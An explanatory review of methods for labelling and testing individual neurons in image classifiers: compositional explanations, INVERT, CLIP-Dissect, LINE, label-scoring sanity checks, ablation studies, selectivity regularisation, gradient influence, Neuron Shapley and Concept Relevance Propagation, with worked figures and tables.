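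The number of possible formulas makes the search difficult. With 1,197 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT, there are about 15 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. The usual solution is beam search, which *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best few. It then joins each of these to every other concept, keeps the best few results, and repeats the joining and selection until the formulas reach a set length. If it keeps ten formulas, each round takes about 36,000 comparisons.

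Beam search can miss the best formula, because the best pair of concepts may include one that scored badly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula and takes about as long as an exhaustive beam search. They found that when concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "leg" do, 10–40% of the earlier beam-search labels were not the best available.

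A search that allows up to three concepts also considers each concept on its own, so its best score is always at least as high as the best single-concept score. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that a longer formula describes the neuron better. The extra concepts should also help predict the neuron's response to new images.

### Labels without pixel masks

Few datasets have outlines for every object, and fully connected neurons have no activation map to compare with them. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced INVERT, which needs only labels for whole images. It reduces each activation map to its average and scores a concept by the area under the curve, or AUC:

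$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c) = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : c(x)=0,\; c(y)=1,\; f(x) < f(y)\}}{\#\{x : c(x)=0\} \times \#\{y : c(y)=1\}}$$

Here f is the neuron's activation, and c is 1 for images that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. The formula gives the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney significance test, so each label also comes with a p-value. INVERT can also build formulas from several concepts.

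The output neurons of a classifier are convenient for testing labeling methods because their correct labels are known. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons, and Network Dissection did so for 19% to 20%. The comparison is unfair to Network Dissection, which is designed to use activation maps and accurate outlines. The classifiers' output neurons have no maps, and Bykov and colleagues had to make the outlines from rectangular boxes. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, Network Dissection was right about 95% of the time, and INVERT was right 95% and 99% of the time.

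INVERT tends to choose narrow labels, because AUC is usually highest for a single rare class. For one ResNet-18 neuron, it produced "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1% of the images, it produced a broader label involving public transport and motor vehicles, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to judge how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect looks for the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron most. Users can choose almost any word list, but CLIP's mistakes can end up in the labels, and Bykov and colleagues object that the method explains one opaque network with another. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the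 logical formulas and the outlines, but a model draws the outlines, so a user can add concepts and rerun only the part of the analysis that those concepts affect.

### Concepts that are not on the list

All these methods assign a concept from a list, even if the right one is missing. For example, INVERT gave the label "African chameleon" to neuron 154 in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, with a label for each type. INVERT now labelled the same, unchanged neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

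A model can write a neuron's label. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, a captioning network trained on descriptions that people wrote for neurons. It writes a phrase for the 15 images that activate a neuron most, but the phrase can be too specific to cover everything the neuron responds to.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a language model to propose labels and an image generator to test them. Their program starts with ten ImageNet class names: the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. It then repeats a short loop:

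1. The language model reads the labels tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
2. The image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score.

After ten rounds, the language model also generates a more general label based on the top three, and the method keeps the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the starting list gave "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". On average, the final label was new for 25% of the neurons.

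LINE can fail if the generator cannot draw the concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues expect to be a problem for medical and satellite images. If a neuron is polysemantic, the loop may also settle on one of the neuron's concepts and miss the others.

Agents such as MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) are language models that can see images and use tools to find, generate and edit them. An agent can, for instance, change an object's colour but keep its shape to test which one a neuron responds to. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider this more informative than a single comparison with CLIP but too expensive for thousands of concepts. They use it to name a few dozen and still recommend that a person check the names.

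### Responses below the peak

MILAN uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, and CLIP-Dissect usually uses the top 100. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network occurs on these images. They silenced each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of the total change and the top 100 for 1.5%. The top 100 are only 0.2% of the set, so strongly activating images do matter more than others, but even the top 10% accounted for less than a third of the change.

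A neuron's weaker responses can also be to a different concept than its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The older methods label only the snow.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, address this by dividing the range of activations into several bands and finding a logical formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that five bands give 15 concepts per neuron, which is hard to make sense of. They prefer to describe the neuron as a weighted sum:

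$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here P is the probability that image x contains concept c, according to dataset labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The weights w come from a regression that predicts the neuron's activation on all images. A search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, until the prediction no longer improves enough. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

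A description of this kind can be tested by simulation. A different SigLIP model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on 10,000 new images. The correlation score compares the predictions with the real activations. The ablation score measures what happens when the predictions replace the real activations inside the network: 1 means that the output stays the same, and 0 means that the predictions work no better than the neuron's average. These are the results for the last stage of ResNet-50:

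| Method | Correlation score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanations, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums do best, as expected, because they have more words and the regression trains them for this task. Even so, the scores are low. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and even the best descriptions are poor substitutes for the neuron inside the network. The single labels do much worse, although many of them look right beside the top images.

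### Carton or cat?

When two things often appear together in a dataset, a program can mislabel a neuron as easily as a person can. If many of the cartons have cats in them, for example, the program may label a neuron that responds to cartons "cat".

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, compare each top image with a similar image that activates the neuron less than average. For a cat in a carton, that might be a cat on a sofa. CLIP represents each image as a vector of length 1, written φ⁺ for the top image and φ⁻ for its partner. The method removes from φ⁺ the part that points in the same direction as φ⁻:

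$$v = \varphi^{+} - \gamma\,\langle \varphi^{+}, \varphi^{-}\rangle\,\varphi^{-}$$

The angle brackets denote the similarity between the two vectors, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from none (0) to all (1). What remains should represent the carton. The program adds up the results for 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose CLIP vector is closest to the sum.

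An older method that uses only the images that activate a neuron most labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "resort area", while the contrastive method labelled it "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. Bouanani and colleagues also generated pictures of each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the neuron, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. Over 200 ResNet-50 neurons, the average was 34% for the contrastive labels and 31% for both CLIP-Dissect and linear explanations. The gap was smaller on ResNet-101, where the contrastive labels averaged 37%, CLIP-Dissect 36% and linear explanations 35%. However, the labels from linear explanations best predicted activations across the whole range.

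Removing everything the two images share can also remove the concept itself. One sparse autoencoder feature responds to elephants, and the similar images used for it showed other animals from the same habitat. The subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant". In a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the paired images were nearly identical, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect.

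### Checking labels on new images

A simple way to test whether a neuron matches a concept is to see whether new pictures of the concept activate it. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) did this for 64 fully connected neurons in an InceptionV3 network they had trained on ten kinds of scene (*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*). They found candidate concepts with Concept Induction, which compares the objects in images that activate a neuron strongly with those in images that activate it weakly. It then searches a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for a description that fits only the strongly activating images.

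For each label, the researchers downloaded up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures they tested activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 labels met this standard. They used the remaining pictures to test whether the neuron responded significantly more to its own concept than to the other neurons' concepts, and 29 of the 32 passed.

The confirmation rule does not account for how the neuron responds to pictures for other labels. Neuron 0, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also to 53% of the pictures for other labels. A neuron labelled "cars" responded to 98% of the car pictures and 73% of the others, and it failed the significance test. A "crosswalk" neuron was much more selective, responding to 81% of the crosswalk pictures and 23% of the others.

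The snowy mountain neuron looks better when judged by the strength of its response. In the significance test, its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures. The 53% seems to include even very weak activations. So the neuron clearly responds more strongly to snowy mountains, but the fact that it is active doesn't establish that the picture shows one. "Snowy mountain" is also one of the ten classes the network was trained to recognize, so this neuron is less of a discovery than the airplane neuron.

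### Which scores can detect a bad label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring neuron labels. It begins with the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The example uses six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
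|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three measures, only IoU singles out "pet" as the best label. The share of active images that fit the label is perfect for "animal", which is too broad. Raters measure this share when they look at a neuron's top images, as they did in the Network Dissection check. The share of fitting images that are active is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. The 80% rule for the snowy mountain neuron is based on this kind of figure.

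Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scores that measure how well a neuron matches a concept. One check randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. A useful score should drop in both cases. Only five scores passed both checks: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

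AUC failed, and a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron separates 100 wheel images perfectly from 9,900 others, so that its AUC is 1. If half of the wheel labels are then deleted, the 50 images that lost their label still activate the neuron strongly, but they are only 50 of the 9,950 images now counted as having no wheel. The AUC falls only to about 0.997, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

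This problem affects some newer methods. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. LINE's main results come from the CoSy benchmark of Kopf and colleagues, which generates pictures of each label and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to other images. LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 on this benchmark, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and also that LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator, so they also calculated correlations on real images. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

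Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. IoU passes, for example, but it still has the ceiling that comes from Network Dissection's cut-off.

### Would other images give the same label?

A label also depends on which images the researcher used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a human concept that fits part of a network instead of a network that fits a human concept. In both cases, the best match on a sample may be partly luck, so the mathematics used to bound the error of a trained network can also bound the error of a label.

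Take the simplest score, accuracy, which is the share of images where the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. If the researcher tries |C| concepts on n randomly drawn images, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The chosen label is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023.

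For IoU, n includes only the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. If there are 600 of them, r rises to 0.095, which is large relative to scores that are often below 0.2. AUC also becomes unreliable for rare concepts. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it is not among the five scores that passed the sanity checks. When a concept is rare, a label can have high accuracy just because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent in nearly every image.

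Yan and colleagues also propose a test that works with any labelling method. It draws a new set of images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and labels the neuron again. After 100 rounds, it reports the smallest group of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the rounds. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection had missed.

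These groups of labels also come with a guarantee, but it assumes that the right concept is on the list and fits clearly better than the others. Without the watermark images, the "African chameleon" neuron would not meet that condition, and a neuron like it could get the same wrong label in all 100 rounds.

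## Which neurons does the network need for a prediction?

A network may not need a neuron for a prediction, even if the neuron's label is correct. To test this, researchers either change the neuron's output and measure how the prediction changes (ablation), or calculate how much each neuron contributes to the prediction (attribution). These methods often disagree about which neurons are important, usually because they measure different things.

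### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues tested all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the same VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the airplane neuron. They ablated the neurons one at a time, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell a given class from the other 364. They ranked the neurons on training images, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on separate validation images, so that a neuron that ranked high by luck would not distort the result.

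For the class "ski resort", the four neurons whose removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons left in the layer | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

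Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. The balanced accuracies understate the damage. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, 64.0% means about 28%, and 53.5% means only about 7%. Yet its accuracy over all classes barely changes.

The bottom row shows that 20 neurons are nearly enough to tell ski resorts from everything else, but not enough to name the other scenes, which is a much harder task.

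Other classes show the same pattern as ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important neurons for each class in turn, balanced accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 neurons instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

In an experiment without ablation, Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered images, the neurons whose activations changed most were the ones that ablation had ranked as most important to the original class and the new one.

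Ablation is simple but slow. Testing 512 neurons on the 36,500 validation images of Places365 takes 18.7 million runs, although a program can store the output of the earlier layers and recompute only the rest.

### Are selective neurons more important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had earlier reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with the ski-resort result. They asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than neurons that respond to many. Their measure of class selectivity is

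$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes. For a convolutional neuron, they first average the activation map. A neuron that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and a neuron that is equally active for all classes scores 0.

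Morcos and colleagues ablated the neurons of three networks one at a time. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or generating images for single neurons, "may be misleading".

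Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the selectivity measure gives low scores to neurons that carry information about many classes. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 on five animal classes and 0 on five vehicle classes separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its selectivity is only (1 − 0.44)/(1 + 0.44) = 0.38. They therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does count this kind of information, and got similar results.

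Class selectivity also differs from concept selectivity. A neuron that responds only to snow could be active for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity might be modest. Morcos and colleagues did not measure concept selectivity and say their result may not apply to it.

### A small average can hide a large loss

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but also measured the loss for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, neuron 115 of the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

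A large loss in one class has little effect on overall accuracy, which is the average over 365 equally large classes. A loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by 50/365 = 0.14 points. For the bed neuron, the losses of 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms account for (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 of the 0.2 points lost overall. Small gains in other classes can further reduce the drop in overall accuracy.

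For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The largest of 365 losses should be read with some caution, because some class will always be the worst hit, even by chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation photographs for each class of scene. If removing a neuron changed the outcome for a random 4% of photographs, half for the better and half for the worse, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 4 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are much larger than that.

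Selectivity predicts this kind of damage well. The more selective a neuron was, the more its worst-hit class lost, although the overall loss tended to be smaller. The concepts a neuron matches are also informative. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to use how well a neuron matched each concept to predict which of the 365 classes would lose most without it. The model was right for 39% of the neurons in two networks it had not been trained on.

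The effect also grows with the number of neurons removed. Removing the five neurons that a class depended on most lowered that class's score by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

The two groups of researchers largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what to conclude from them. Someone who wants to shrink a network without losing accuracy should look at the average loss. The loss on bedrooms is more relevant to why the network called a photograph a bedroom, and selective neurons are important by that measure.

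### AlexNet and ResNet-18

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing any part of a layer's activity would do as much damage as removing a single neuron. They compared each neuron with random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. To remove a random direction, they rotated the layer's activity onto new axes, set the values along one axis to zero and rotated the result back.

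In the last convolutional stages of both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a neuron reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. The two kinds of removal differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy. So the newer, deeper ResNet-18 also depends on single neurons for particular classes, as AlexNet does.

It is harder to tell whether ResNet-18 depends on single neurons less than AlexNet does, because the two networks differ in more than depth. ResNet-18 has twice as many neurons in its last convolutional layer, and it uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations to a standard average and spread during training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, its overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing single neurons lowered its accuracy on particular classes by less. Dropout, which randomly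 switched off half the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer during training, had a stronger effect. It spread the information about each class over many neurons and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Shortcut connections in a ResNet complicate the comparison further. Zhou and colleagues ablate a neuron by setting its filter's weights to zero, but the shortcut may still carry what earlier blocks contributed to the same channel, so the ablation can be incomplete.

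### Can a network do without selective neurons?

Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

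Here μ_SI is the average class selectivity of the network's convolutional neurons. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy still matched the ordinary network's at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below that level only when selectivity was reduced further. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

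The network might have kept its selectivity in combinations of neurons, which the penalty would not detect. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty made little difference. Bau and colleagues found most of VGG-16's object detectors in the last convolutional layers, so the evidence is weakest in the layers most relevant to those detectors.

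Lower selectivity also makes networks better at handling blurred and noisy images but more vulnerable to deliberate attacks, according to a summary of the research by Meta AI (2020).

These results are compatible with the ski-resort experiment. Training can produce an accurate network with few selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still fail to recognize ski resorts when it loses its selective neurons.

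### How ablation can mislead

Other neurons may do the same job as the one removed, as with the hypothetical neuron 87. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for such redundancy in a network with only 30 hidden neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing two neurons together did more damage than the two single removals combined, which suggests that some neurons could partly stand in for each other. Removing one neuron even raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, although it lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

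Damage can also be temporary. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and recovered most of the lost accuracy with a single round of retraining. Ablation without retraining therefore measures what a network currently uses, which may be much more than the task requires.

The result also depends on what replaces the neuron's output. Researchers usually use zero, but later layers rarely receive zero from a neuron that is nearly always active. They can instead use the neuron's average output over many images, which removes the information but keeps the usual level. However, Morcos and colleagues found that the average did significantly more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because many neurons are inactive on most images, which makes a constant moderate activation more unusual than zero. Studies that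 use different replacements are not strictly comparable.

### Dividing a class score among neurons

In GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, the last convolutional neurons feed directly into a linear output, so their contributions can be calculated exactly. The raw score of class k is

$$S_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\bar a_j$$

where ā_j is the average of neuron j's activation map, w_kj is its weight for the class and b_k is a constant. Neuron j contributes w_kj × ā_j. The contributions and the constant add up to the score, and setting a neuron to zero lowers the score by exactly its contribution. One run of the network is enough to calculate all of them. Each contribution can also be divided among the positions of the activation map, which shows where in the image it comes from.

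Even in this simple case, there is more than one way to decide which neuron is the most important. Here is an invented example with three neurons and one photograph:

| Neuron | Weight for the class | Activation on this image | Usual activation | Drop in score if set to zero | Drop in score if set to its usual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
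| C | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The score is most sensitive to small changes in neuron A, because A has the largest weight. Neuron B contributes most to the score, but it contributes the same amount on a typical image, so it explains little of this photograph's high score. Neuron C best explains why the score is high.

A neuron's contribution to one class can also be misleading without its contributions to the others. If neuron C has a weight of 1.5 for "igloo", it adds 2.5 to the score for "ski resort" but 3.75 to the score for "igloo", so it makes the network more likely to choose "igloo" over "ski resort". Explaining why the network chose one class over another requires the difference between the neuron's contributions to the two.

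Exact division works only for neurons that feed straight into a linear output. Nonlinear steps follow VGG-16's convolutional neurons and the earlier neurons in any network, so attributing a prediction to them requires an approximation or many repeated ablations.

### Influence on a chosen question

One approximation uses the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes as a neuron's activation changes. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the influence of neuron j as the average gradient over a set of images:

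$$\chi_j(f, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}(x)\right]$$

The user chooses both f and P. The quantity f can be the score for one class or the difference between two scores. The distribution P can be a single photograph, all photographs of a class or a whole dataset. Calculating the gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per image, however many neurons there are.

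The choice of f can change which neurons are most influential. For a photograph of a sports car, Leino and colleagues first asked which neurons in a middle layer of VGG-16 most influenced "sports car". The top two responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they asked which neurons favoured "sports car" over "convertible", the top neuron responded to the roof.

To test the measure, they kept only the most influential positive and negative neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and silenced the rest. The table shows the share of each class's images that the network recognised. None of the networks wrongly assigned other test images to these classes.

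| Class | Whole network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

An improvement over the whole network is not very surprising, since silencing the other neurons weakens the competing classes. Leino and colleagues also picked the number of neurons that worked best, which makes both methods look better than they would with a fixed number. The difference between the two methods is more informative. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the whole network when chosen by influence, but at least half were needed when chosen by activation, so a strongly active neuron may contribute little to the prediction.

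Gradients are limited because they describe only small changes. Suppose a score rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the neuron appears to have no influence, even though setting its activation to zero would remove the whole increase in the score.

### Sharing credit between redundant neurons

Single ablations and gradients both handle redundancy poorly. Suppose a classifier has two wheel neurons and recognises 90% of bicycles with both, 90% with either one, and 50% with neither. Removing one neuron changes nothing, so single ablation gives each a score of zero, although removing both lowers the recognition rate by 40 percentage points.

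Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a group's reward fairly among its members. The value of neuron i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

where N is the set of all neurons and V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally. An equivalent procedure is to remove all the neurons in a random order, note how much performance falls when neuron i goes, and average over all orders. In the example, a wheel neuron costs nothing if it goes first and 40 points if it goes second, so each neuron gets an average of 20.

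The exact calculation requires testing every possible subset of filters, which is impractical for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later version of GoogLeNet. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove filters in randomly sampled orders, stop each pass when the network has nearly failed, and spend most of the computation on neurons that might belong in the top 100. They replace a removed filter's output with its average instead of zero. The calculation still took about 45 million runs of the network, or 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

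Removing the 10 highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The top 100 filters were more common in the early layers, which detect general patterns shared by many classes.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered to one class but not to overall accuracy. For zebras, an important filter responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to dumbbells and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

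For these class-specific filters, Shapley values worked better than single ablation. They also worked better than neuron conductance, a gradient-based method that took almost as long to run (19 hours). Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" left accuracy on that class at 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with the conductance ranking. The test had only 25 photographs, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large. Lowering overall accuracy by the same amount took about twice as many filters with conductance as with Shapley values.

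Shapley values give less credit to redundant neurons in a large network than the two-neuron example suggests. Inception-v3 usually fails after losing fewer than 1,500 of its 17,216 filters, or about 9%. Removing a neuron with no substitute can have an effect whenever it is among the first 9% removed. If the neuron has one perfect substitute, both must be among that 9%, and the substitute must be removed first. If the effect is otherwise the same, the neuron with a substitute gets only about 4% of the other's Shapley value. It would therefore rank far lower, though still above the zero it gets from single ablation.

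### Neurons for "mammal"

ImageNet has classes for particular mammals, such as Siberian husky, but no class for mammals in general. There is therefore no "mammal" score to divide among the neurons. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, get around this by training a separate classifier for the concept:

1. They group the ImageNet classes into broader concepts using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a husky is a dog and a dog is a mammal.
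2. For each image, they use gradients to find the positions in a layer's activation maps that matter most for the concept.
3. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations at these positions from those for other concepts and for the background.
4. They estimate each neuron's Shapley value in this classifier.

In a late layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Neuron 199 contributed to "mammal" and "bird", but also to "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. The "mammal" classifier had an F1 score of only 0.04 in an early layer (1 is perfect) and about 0.8 in the late one.

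The Shapley step took about five minutes on one graphics card because it analyses a small linear classifier instead of the whole network. HINT therefore measures how much a neuron helps this classifier recognise mammals from the layer's activity, but VGG-19 may not use the neuron that way when it classifies a husky. The formula also takes absolute values, so a high score can mean that the neuron is evidence either for or against the concept.

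Wang and colleagues tested the scores by using the top 20 neurons to locate objects in photographs. These neurons did better than 20 random ones and the 20 with the largest weights in the linear classifier. This supports the link between the neurons and the concept, but ablating the neurons in VGG-19 would test more directly whether its predictions depend on them.

### Tracing a prediction backwards

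Concept Relevance Propagation does explain the network's own prediction, and it takes about as long as one backward pass. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start with a class score and divide it among the neurons in the layer before. They then divide each neuron's share, called its relevance, in the same way, and continue back to the pixels:

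$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and a_i w_ij is the activation of an earlier neuron i times its weight. If three earlier neurons supply 4, 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 3, they receive relevances of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3. In the step back from a linear output, the rule gives the same weight-times-activation contributions as before.

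To study one neuron, the method blocks the relevance of all other neurons in the same layer and passes the remaining relevance back to the image. The resulting heatmap shows the parts of the image through which that neuron affected the chosen class.

Neurons with similar activations can differ greatly in relevance. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found several neurons that all respond to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, two neurons for round buttons counted towards "remote control", and a neuron for keyboard layouts counted against it. On a photograph of a laptop, the roles were almost exactly reversed. Someone who looked only at the activations might conclude that the neurons were interchangeable.

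Removing a highly relevant neuron may not change the prediction either, because relevance describes how the network reached its score, not what would happen without that neuron. Achtibat and colleagues identified the 20 neurons most relevant to the watermarked part of a photograph of a safe, then ablated them by setting them to zero one after another. The watermark had helped the network but was not decisive, because the network could recognise the safe from other evidence.

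### Tests from 2025 and 2026

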